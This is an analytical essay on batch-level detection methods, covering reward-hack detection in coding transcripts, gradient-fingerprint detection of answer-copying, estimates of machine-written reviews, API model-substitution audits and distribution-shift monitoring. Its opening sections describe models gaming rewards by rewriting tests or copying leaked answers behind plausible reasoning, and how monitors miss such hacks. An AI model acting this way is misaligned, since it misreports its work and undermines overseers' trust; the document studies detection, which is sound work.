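Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. A coding model told to make the tests pass might rewrite the tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a Patronus AI benchmark of 517 coding session transcripts, of which 249 are benign and 268 contain at least one hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them and rejected about one in five of the originals.

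The judge is a language model that reads either one transcript or a group of five or ten, in which 25%, 50% or 90% are benign. It gives a decision, a confidence and a description of any hack for each transcript, so judging in groups is a form of transductive scoring. GPT-5.2's "detection rate" rose from 45% on single transcripts to 63% in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, 34 points in groups of ten.

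The detection rate is a macro F1 score, although the paper's introduction describes it as the share of hacks caught. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for finding hacks and the F1 for finding benign transcripts.

This measure heavily penalises a judge that is reluctant to flag transcripts. Flipping a coin for every transcript in the benchmark would score about 50%, more than GPT-5.2's 45%. A judge that never flags a benign transcript would score 45% by catching about 12% of the hacks, and 63% by catching about 35%. On single transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed very many hacks. Grouping may therefore have made the judges more willing to flag transcripts without making them better at telling hacks from honest work. An AUROC computed from the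 judges' confidence scores would help separate the two effects.

### Why did grouping help?

Deshpande and colleagues attribute the judges' correct judgments to comparison. They read 34 transcripts per judge and found that judges often contrasted the suspicious behaviour with a legitimate alternative when they were correct. Judges that missed a hack often reasoned that the user had accepted the result.

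They also measured the "Match Rate", an F1 score for describing the right kind of hack. For single transcripts it was between 0.35 and 0.41 for every judge. It rose by roughly 35% in groups of five, with little further gain in groups of ten. It also rose for every judge as the benign share went from 25% to 90%. (Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-5.2 a Match Rate of 61% on single transcripts, counting only correctly identified hacks. The lower range may also count the missed ones.)

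Class balance could explain part of the gain in detection rate. The table shows the score of a judge that catches half of the hacks and flags 5% of the benign transcripts in every group.

| Benign share | F1 for hacks | F1 for benign transcripts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The judge's score rises by 12 points even though its ability is the same in every row. Deshpande and colleagues don't break the detection rate down by benign share, so we don't know how large this effect is in their results. The effect is less likely to explain the Match Rate, which concerns the descriptions of hacks.

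The prompt may also affect the results. The published instructions tell the judge that it is analysing multiple transcripts and should compare them to find outliers. There is no separate version for single transcripts, where the judge has nothing to compare and might label nothing an outlier. The wording is misleading when 75% of a group are hacks, because the benign transcripts are then the outliers. That could also explain why the Match Rate rose with the share of benign transcripts.

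A fairer experiment would use a separate prompt for single transcripts. It would also include a condition in which the judge sees each new transcript beside a few known benign ones. This condition would be per-input scoring with a trusted set. If it worked as well as grouping, an operator could judge each transcript as it arrives.

TRACE groups also differ from those in real training. Deshpande and colleagues modelled them on a training method in which a model attempts the same task several times, but each TRACE transcript is a separate scenario. Several attempts at one task would be easier to compare. However, if the task has an obvious loophole, most attempts may use it, and the hack would then look normal.

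### Clustering by gradient

Some hacks leave no sign in the text. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained a model on maths problems whose prompts contained the answer, disguised as a problem number. The model learned to copy the answer while writing out plausible steps that seemed to lead to it. Their detector works on a whole batch of answers:

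1. For each answer, compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. To save computation, use only small matrices added to five of the model's layers.
2. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers and rescale it to a length of 1. This is the answer's fingerprint.
3. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
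4. Have a strong language model label the 16 answers closest to each centre. The cluster with the larger share of honest answers counts as honest.
5. Score every answer by its distances from the two centres.

Thirty-two labels are thus enough to score the whole batch. On logic questions, where the model could hack by guessing among the options, the method had an F1 of about 80%. A method that cuts the reasoning short, to see whether the model already has the answer, reached about 60%, and a language model that read the reasoning reached about 40%. On coding problems the figures were about 80%, 60% and 10%. (The method that cuts reasoning short is also called TRACE but has no connection with the benchmark.)

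F1 depends on how common hacks are. In the coding experiment, 81% of answers were hacks by step 300 of training. If the reported F1 is for the hacking class, flagging every answer at that step would score about 90%, higher than any of the three methods scored.

The comparison also doesn't separate the benefits of gradients, labels and the batch. On maths problems, Wang and colleagues clustered text embeddings and hidden activations in the same way, and both did worse than gradients at most training steps. So the gradients helped, but no experiment measures the benefit of the batch alone. An operator could measure it by fixing the two cluster centres after one batch and scoring later answers individually.

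Clustering has the weaknesses one would expect of a batch method. Performance fell once hacks exceeded 90% of the answers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to k-means favouring clusters of similar size. On the logic questions, a third cluster appeared late in training and two clusters no longer fitted the data. The clusters also mixed hacks with honest answers. At step 10 on the maths problems, about 34% of the answers in the "hacking" cluster were honest.

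The scores were still useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues took a partly trained model that solved 30.5% of maths problems without relying on leaked answers, and trained it further on its own correct answers. Choosing those answers by gradient fingerprint raised the figure to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for choosing them at random. A model trained without the leaked answers reached 48.4%.

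### How much of a collection is machine-written?

Estimating what share of a collection was written by a language model is easier than telling whether a model wrote one particular document, because the estimate doesn't require classifying each document. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and Madasu (2025) tested 18 detectors using 788,984 machine-written peer reviews paired with human ones, and found that individual machine-written reviews are hard to identify.

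Suppose a certain adjective appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 2% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 290 of 100,000 sentences, or 0.29%, the estimated machine-written share is (0.29 − 0.1)/(2 − 0.1), or 10%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. But the adjective can't reliably identify individual machine-written sentences, because 98% of them don't contain it and nearly a third of the sentences that do contain it are human.

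Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, apply this idea to all adjectives at once. They count how often each adjective occurs in old human reviews and in reviews that they had a language model write about the same papers. These frequencies give P(x) and Q(x), the probabilities of the adjectives in sentence x if a human or a machine wrote it. The estimated share is the α that maximises

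Σ log((1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all sentences in the collection.

The validation tests mixed human and machine-written reviews in known proportions, with up to 25% machine-written. The method's estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for reviews from the same conference series and within 2.4 points for other conferences. The best per-document detector was off by up to 6.2 and 11.2 points, respectively, on the same task.

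They then estimated the share of sentences that a language model had written or substantially modified in reviews from four conferences.

| Conference | Last reviews before ChatGPT | 2023–24 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | not available | 16.9% |

The true share before ChatGPT was presumably close to zero, so the first column shows how much the method overestimates when the share is that low. The EMNLP estimate is the highest but also the least certain, because it has no pre-ChatGPT figure to check it against. Reviews in the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant increase.

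A larger collection reduces random error but not this kind of bias. If human writers in the one-adjective example started using the word twice as often, a collection with no machine-written text would appear to be 5% machine-written. The vocabulary of language models also changes, and Liang and colleagues advise generating the reference text with the model people are most likely to have used.

The method can also compare groups of reviews. Estimated use of language models was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in reviews by people who reported low confidence. The thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) repeats these findings and notes that some trends in a collection may be too subtle to detect in individual texts. These findings don't show that any particular reviewer used a model. A high estimate also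 doesn't mean that models wrote whole reviews, because using a model to expand a reviewer's notes into full text raises the estimate too.

### When all the texts have one author

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that machine-written text is almost always detectable with enough samples, because the total variation distance between the human and machine distributions grows with the number of texts. They assume that all the texts come from the same source, such as a social media account run by either a person or a bot. Under this assumption, classifying the account also classifies every post on it.

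The assumption fails if a person writes most posts and uses a language model for a few. The method of Liang and colleagues is more suitable for such a mixture. It may also be impossible to collect more samples. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that an investigator can prompt a suspected bot many times, but a teacher can't collect more samples of the same student essay.

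Chakraborty and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the texts are independent. They extend it to texts that fall into related groups, such as sentences on one topic, and find that the number of texts needed rises with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence. A standard formula for averages gives a rough guide to the size of this effect. If texts come in groups of c with correlation r inside each group, n of them provide about as much information as n/(1 + (c − 1)r) independent texts. With ten posts on each of ten topics and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 posts provide about as much information as 18 independent ones.

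### Is a service running the model it advertises?

Many people use language models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a company's servers. The company might save money by substituting a cheaper model, or a quantized one, which stores its weights with fewer digits. Users can tell little from a single response, because the original model could usually have produced it too.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a two-sample test. They send the same 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collect an average of ten completions per prompt from each. Each prompt asks for the continuation of a random 100-character excerpt from Wikipedia. They compute the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of completions, comparing completions only when they answer the same prompt. Their kernel counts the positions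 at which two completions have the same token (a word or part of a word). Counting only identical completions would be less sensitive, because long completions rarely repeat exactly.

The table shows the power of this test at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues had to compare characters when testing one model against another, because different models divide text into different tokens.

| Change | Compared by | Power |
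|---|---|---|
| Quantization or watermarking | Token | 77% (median) |
| Llama-3 8B replaced by Llama-3.1 8B | Character | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 8B replaced by its 70B version | Character | 75% |
| Replacement from another model family | Character | 100% |

The test's power was much lower than the median against 16-bit weights, the mildest form of quantization tried. The test detected additional training on computer code more than half of the time, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

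In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, and flagged 11. They counted both full-precision and 16-bit weights as legitimate, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. This rule controls the false-alarm rate but reduces the test's power. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

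A failed test shows that the outputs differ, not necessarily that they are worse. Gao and colleagues found that, on a coding benchmark, the distance between two providers explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences (R² = 0.392).

More recent audits use different outputs. *AgentProv* (2026) prompts a model to choose among software tools and compares how often the service and the reference choose each one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prompt for random numbers or strings, because each model produces its own patterns in response. Their method, IRIS, trains a classifier on these patterns. Using sets of responses from several queries, it distinguished Qwen3 models of different sizes with an AUROC of 0.99.

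More sensitive tests are more likely to flag harmless differences. In a live audit, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to real differences in quantization and low-level software. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that comparing a service with a single reference installation confuses such legitimate choices with substitution.

### When only some requests go to another model

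A dishonest provider may send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* describes small fractions as the hard case for detection and the economically relevant one, since the provider saves money while most responses stay the same.

IRIS averages the scores if the provider has replaced the advertised model completely, because every response then carries some evidence. If the provider has replaced it for only some requests, an average would dilute the evidence, so IRIS instead counts "tells", which are responses that score above a threshold the advertised model rarely exceeds.

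Suppose 5% of the advertised model's responses are tells and 60% of the substitute's are. If 30% of requests go to the substitute, the overall rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60%, or 21.5%. With 30 queries, an auditor who raises an alarm at five or more tells will wrongly accuse an honest provider less than 2% of the time and catch this dishonest provider about 80% of the time. The auditor can also estimate the diverted share from the count. Seven tells in 30 is 23.3%, which implies a share of (23.3 − 5)/(60 − 5), or 33%. This is the same calculation as for the adjective in human and machine-written sentences.

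If only 3% of requests go to the substitute, the tell rate is 6.65%, and the auditor needs about 1,200 queries for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The number of queries rises so steeply as the substitute's share falls because honest responses also produce tells. If they never did, a single tell would prove substitution, and the auditor would need only nine queries for an 80% chance of seeing one if 30% of requests went to the substitute, or 89 if 3% did.

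In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected when 30% of requests were diverted to a substitute model, with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that its probes could tell apart well enough. When the auditor had samples from the substitute in advance, IRIS estimated the diverted share to within 0.04 of the true value.

A provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and answer those with the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore tests each prompt separately and combines the p-values in a way that preserves strong evidence from a few prompts. The Cauchy combination test turns each p-value p into tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results, and converts the average back into a p-value.

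Suppose one of 20 prompts has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other 19 have p-values of 0.5. The combined p-value is 0.002, whereas Fisher's method gives about 0.28 because the 19 uninformative prompts outweigh the informative one.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Providers can use the same statistics to look for customer misuse when no single request is clearly harmful. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of ordinary requests and 6% of requests from an abusive account. One flagged request is weak evidence of abuse. But over 500 requests, an ordinary account would get about 10 flags and the abusive one about 30, a difference of more than six standard deviations. This is evidence about the account as a whole, and most of its individual requests may still look normal.

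This works only if the provider knows which requests belong together. If the same person spreads the 500 requests over 50 accounts, each account averages 0.6 flags instead of 0.2, a difference far too small to act on. The provider would first have to link the accounts, for instance through shared payment details or similar timing, and then pool their requests.

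## What does batch scoring cost in use?

Batch scoring gives no result until the batch is complete. A clinic that takes 20 X-rays a day needs 25 days to fill a batch of 500, and until then it may be relying on a model that no longer works. Smaller batches fill sooner but miss weaker shifts. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* points out that nobody knows beforehand how much data a given shift will take to detect, which makes it hard to choose a good batch size.

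### Testing before the batch is full

If the operator tests all the images collected so far every day and raises an alarm as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. For a test on the mean repeated at equal intervals, the probability of at least one false alarm is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as testing continues.

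In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They computed a lower bound on this probability that should be too high in 10% of runs. The bound had this error rate when they checked it only once per run, after any number of tosses. When they recomputed it throughout each run, the share of runs in which it was too high at least once soon passed 10%.

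A Bonferroni correction can divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the looks. In one version that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the i-th look gets a share proportional to 1/i². With a total rate of 5%, the tenth look then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.0003. This keeps false alarms within the permitted rate but loses power, because it ignores the overlap in data between successive looks.

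Sequential methods allow for repeated looks from the start. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To detect a scanner that adds 0.3 to every image's contrast, the operator keeps a running total S and updates it with each contrast x:

S ← max(0, S + x − 0.15).

A normal image lowers the total by 0.15 on average, and a shifted one raises it by 0.15. The quantity x − 0.15 is proportional to the log-likelihood ratio for this shift. The total can't fall below zero, so a long normal history doesn't delay the alarm. With an alarm level of 14, false alarms occur about once every 2,000 normal images, the same rate as when separate batches of 100 are tested at the 5% level. The table gives the approximate average number of shifted images that arrive before the alarm, if the shift can begin at any point in a batch.

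| Added to every image | Batches of 100 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 79 |
| 1 | 67 | 17 |

The gain is larger for the strong shift, which fixed-batch scoring can't detect until the batch is full. However, this CUSUM requires a known distribution of normal scores and a guess at the size and direction of the shift.

A conformal test martingale requires neither. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the data have changed. Each new input gets a p-value from the rank of its score among all inputs so far. In one simple scheme, each p-value p multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(2√p), which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.625 for a p-value of 0.64. If the data haven't changed, the p-values are uniform and the average multiplier is 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator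 checks. If the first two p-values were both 0.01, the money would reach 25 units, enough for an alarm at that threshold.

Unlike CUSUM, this method compares new inputs with earlier ones instead of with a fixed standard, so it can't detect a shift that happened before monitoring began. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that even when 100 normal inputs came first, a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10% was detected in only a small fraction of runs. Slow drift was also hard to detect. As shifted inputs accumulate, they become part of the data used for comparison, and the evidence of a shift can start to shrink.

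### When inputs are related

The square-root rule for pooling assumes independent inputs. X-rays from one day share staff, equipment and perhaps a flu outbreak, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose each score has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n scores consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

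σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The mean of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 100 images with a correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective batch size is 100/10.9, or about 9. A larger batch hardly helps, since the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

If the operator ignores the correlation, a one-sided test on the mean that should give 5% false alarms gives 31%. Raising the threshold to restore 5% cuts the power against a shift of 0.3 from 91% to 23%. Spreading the batch over more days or more patients is better. Ten images from each of ten unrelated days, with the same correlation within each day, give an effective batch size of 53.

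The alarm level should also come from data with the same correlation. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt set theirs by splitting trusted data at random, which suits independent rows but here would split up rows from the same day. An operator could instead compare whole past days with the rest of the trusted data.

P-values computed from the same trusted set are correlated even when the inputs are unrelated. Bates and colleagues show that with n trusted inputs, the correlation between the p-values of two normal test inputs is 1/(n + 2). This is tiny for any one pair, but the combined effect grows with the size of the batch. When the test set is three times as large as the trusted set, the variance of the combined statistic is four times too large, and Fisher's method at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of 20.5%. For one trusted set in ten, the rate exceeds 71%. Bates and colleagues give a corrected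 threshold, but the correction hardly matters with 2,000 trusted images and a batch of 100, where the uncorrected false-alarm rate is only about 5.4%.

### Differences that do not matter

Large batches have the opposite problem, because tests on them detect differences too small to matter. If a software update adds 0.01 standard deviations to every image's contrast, a test on a batch of 100 almost never detects the change. A test on 100,000 independent images detects it 94% of the time, although the AUROC for a single image is 0.503. The distribution has changed, but the operator has no reason to act.

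Some larger changes are expected too. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a camera system whose trusted images cover day and night. A night-time batch with only wolves and owls shouldn't raise an alarm, but a daytime batch with owls should. The paper's test lets the operator name a context that may vary freely, such as the time of day, and then looks for changes that the context doesn't explain.

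The test sets aside the contexts of a quarter of the new inputs. For each of these contexts, it computes a maximum mean discrepancy that gives much weight only to trusted and new inputs from similar contexts, then averages the results. Cobb and Van Looveren relabel each input as "trusted" or "new" at random, with a probability that depends on its context, because an ordinary permutation test would mix day and night images freely.

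The false-alarm test used 1,000 trusted inputs and 1,000 new ones. The new inputs' contexts covered a narrower range, but the inputs were otherwise unchanged. The table gives the largest gap between the distribution of the p-values and the uniform distribution they should follow. With 100 runs, a gap of 0.05 to 0.15 is normal. The middle method first picks trusted inputs with matching contexts, then runs an ordinary test.

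| Spread of contexts in new data | Ordinary MMD | Matched trusted inputs | Context-aware test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

A gap near 1 means that almost every p-value was close to zero, so the ordinary test raised an alarm nearly every time.

A test can ignore changes that the context explains without losing power. One experiment used ImageNet photographs in six broad classes, with the classifier's predictions as the context. The context-aware test was more powerful than ordinary MMD when one or two classes had changed, and about equally powerful when three or more had. But it needs trusted data from every context that appears in the batch. It also ignores harmful changes that the context explains, such as a rise in the share of night-time images when the classifier works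 badly at night.

### Testing for harm

A more direct approach is to test whether the model's error rate has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this when the correct answers become known, either immediately or later. The operator chooses a tolerance, say 5 percentage points of accuracy. The alarm level is this tolerance plus an upper confidence bound on the error rate for trusted data. As answers arrive, the method updates a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the alarm level. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so checking it repeatedly doesn't increase the false-alarm rate.

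In simulations, 1,000 trusted examples left a margin of about 2.5 points. If the model gets 10% of trusted examples wrong, the alarm level is about 17.5%. On handwritten digits, the method separated harmful changes from harmless ones where a person looking at the images might not. Shifting the digits sideways was the only tested distortion that consistently harmed the classifier, although it looks mild. Of three levels of fog on small photographs, only the thickest consistently did harm.

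Averaging since the start can greatly delay detection. Suppose a model has had a 10% error rate over 10,000 inputs and the rate then jumps to 30%. The average doesn't reach 15% until another 3,333 inputs have arrived, even without any allowance for uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every input and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ inputs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another sequential method to the same problem and finds that the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in loss, so the worst failures should be the quickest to detect.

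The correct answer to a medical or credit decision may take months to arrive. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* therefore trains a second model to predict the first one's errors, and tracks the share of inputs with a high predicted error. The predictions can be poor, because they only need to separate large errors from small ones. In experiments on four tabular datasets, the second model explained under 30% of the variation in errors, but still caught 40% to 90% of the high-error inputs after a shift. Usually, under 25% of the inputs it flagged were false positives. The shifts introduced groups that the experimenters had largely removed from the first model's training data. The second model had probably seen labelled examples of those groups, so an entirely new kind of input would be a harder test.

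Detectron, the method from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, also works without labels. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on its training data but disagree with it on the new batch. Doing both is hard when the batch contains inputs like those the model has learned to handle. If the new classifiers disagree with the model much more on the batch than on trusted batches of the same size, the model's answers on the new batch are poorly supported by its training. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate for the version of Detectron that measures the classifiers' combined uncertainty.

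| Data | Detectron, 10 inputs | Best other method, 10 | Detectron, 50 inputs | Best other method, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% | 42% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart-disease records | 45% | 15% | 100% | 98% |
| New photographs like CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 92% | 74% |

Detectron reduces the delay considerably, but it requires more training. It first runs 100 rounds of training on trusted data, then trains up to five classifiers in a similar way for each batch. All three shifts lowered the model's accuracy, so the table doesn't show whether Detectron also raises an alarm when a shift is harmless.

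*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that earlier methods based on disagreement give no guarantee against alarms for harmless shifts. Its method, D3M, also uses disagreement but doesn't retrain the model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average error over time and aims to detect harmful shifts sooner while controlling false alarms.

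### Finding the inputs responsible

A batch alarm doesn't show which inputs to inspect. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) introduces DetectShift, which narrows down what changed by testing separately for changes in the inputs, in the labels and in the relation between them. This can help an operator decide how to retrain a model, but DetectShift needs some labelled new data and still doesn't identify individual inputs.

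To flag individuals, the operator can compute a conformal p-value for each input in the batch. With n trusted inputs that the detector didn't train on, it is

p = (1 + number of trusted scores at least as high)/(n + 1).

The operator then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose which inputs to flag. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of normal inputs among those flagged, at or below a chosen level q. In a batch of m inputs, the operator finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iq/m, and flags the i inputs with the smallest p-values.

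Suppose a batch has ten X-rays, the trusted set has 999, and q is 10%. The limit for the i-th smallest p-value is then i × 0.01.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.190 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.340 | 0.07 | No | No |
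| 8 | 0.520 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.710 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.930 | 0.10 | No | No |

The procedure flags five images. The fourth image's p-value is above its own limit, but the procedure flags it because the fifth's is within its limit. A Bonferroni correction at the same level would flag only two images, because it would require p-values of at most 0.01.

The usual proof for this procedure assumes independent p-values or a suitable form of dependence. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the dependence among conformal p-values the main challenge in this setting. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence has a suitable form, and that the false discovery rate is at most q times the share of normal inputs in the batch. If seven of the ten X-rays are normal, the rate is at most 7%.

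This guarantee holds on average over many batches and trusted sets, but an operator usually has only one trusted set. With 100 trusted inputs, a threshold meant to flag 10% of normal inputs may well flag more than 15%. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of trusted sets. With 1,000 trusted inputs, their adjustment raises an ordinary p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, which reduces power somewhat.

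Larger batches also need larger trusted sets. Flagging a single anomaly among 1,000 inputs at q = 10% requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, which takes at least 9,999 trusted inputs. If a shift is too weak to show in individual inputs, the procedure may flag nothing even when the batch alarm is correct.

### When the same input gets different results

In the example, the procedure flags the fourth and fifth X-rays partly because of the first three. If those three had p-values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the fourth and fifth would keep their p-values of 0.041 and 0.046 but rank first and second, with limits of 0.01 and 0.02, so the procedure would flag neither.

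With transductive scoring, the score also changes with the batch. A simple version measures each image's distance from the batch mean in standard deviations and flags distances above 1.96. In a normal batch, where contrast has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an image with a contrast of 2.2 is flagged. If 30% of the batch comes from a scanner that adds 1 to the contrast, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 1.1, so the same image scores 1.73 and passes. A radiographer who asks why one image was flagged and an identical one wasn't will need a record of both batches.

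When most of a batch is anomalous, the anomalies can look normal and make normal images look anomalous. If 80 of 100 images have an artefact that adds 4, the batch mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is about 1.9. The detector then flags 31% of the normal images and 0.2% of those with the artefact. If the operator adds 900 trusted images to the batch before scoring, the detector flags 78% of the images with the artefact and under 1% of the normal images. But the more trusted images the operator adds, the closer this detector comes to ordinary per-input scoring. An informed adversary may also exploit the composition of a batch, as *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) shows for the flagging procedure above.

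### Combining an immediate threshold with a daily test

An operator can limit many of these drawbacks by using both a per-input threshold and a batch test. Suppose a hospital takes 500 X-rays a day and gives each one an anomaly score. On normal images, the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and any two scores from the same day have a correlation of 0.01.

The per-input detector flags any image with a p-value of at most 0.002 (a score above 2.88) as soon as it arrives, which gives one false alarm a day on average. Every evening, a batch test with a 1% false-alarm rate checks whether the day's mean score is too high. The effective sample size is 500/5.99, or about 83, so the daily mean has a standard deviation of 0.11 and the alarm level is 0.25. Together, the two detectors give about 1.01 false alarms a day.

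| Day | Per-input alarms, on average | Probability of an evening alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 1% |
| One image has an artefact that adds 4 | 1.9 | 1% |
| A new scanner adds 0.3 to every score | 2.5 | 66% |
| A new scanner adds 1 to every score | 15 | Over 99.9% |

The per-input detector catches the artefact 87% of the time, within moments, while the evening test is no use for it. With the weaker scanner shift, the per-input detector would raise 2.5 alarms instead of one, which wouldn't stand out, but the evening test has an 88% chance of detecting the shift by the second day. If the operator had treated the 500 images as independent, the evening test would give a false alarm about every six days.

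The hospital can detect the stronger shift before evening by also raising a batch alarm at the fifth per-input alarm of the day. Fewer than 1% of normal days reach a fifth per-input alarm. With the stronger shift, it comes after about 165 images, a third of the way through the day. The hospital still gets fewer than 1.02 false alarms a day in total.

These figures depend on the trusted set. With 10,000 trusted images, about 20 lie above the per-input threshold, so the true false-alarm rate typically differs from the intended rate by about a fifth. The hospital may get 0.8 or 1.2 false alarms a day instead of one.

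After an evening alarm, the operator can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the day's p-values. A short list of flagged images suggests that a few images are faulty, while an empty list suggests that many images have changed slightly. A radiologist can then check a random sample of the day's diagnoses to help determine whether the change has done any harm.

An even weaker shift of 0.1 has an 8% chance of being detected each evening, so detection takes about 13 days on average. A CUSUM on the daily means, with the same false alarm rate of one every 100 days, would shorten this to about seven days.
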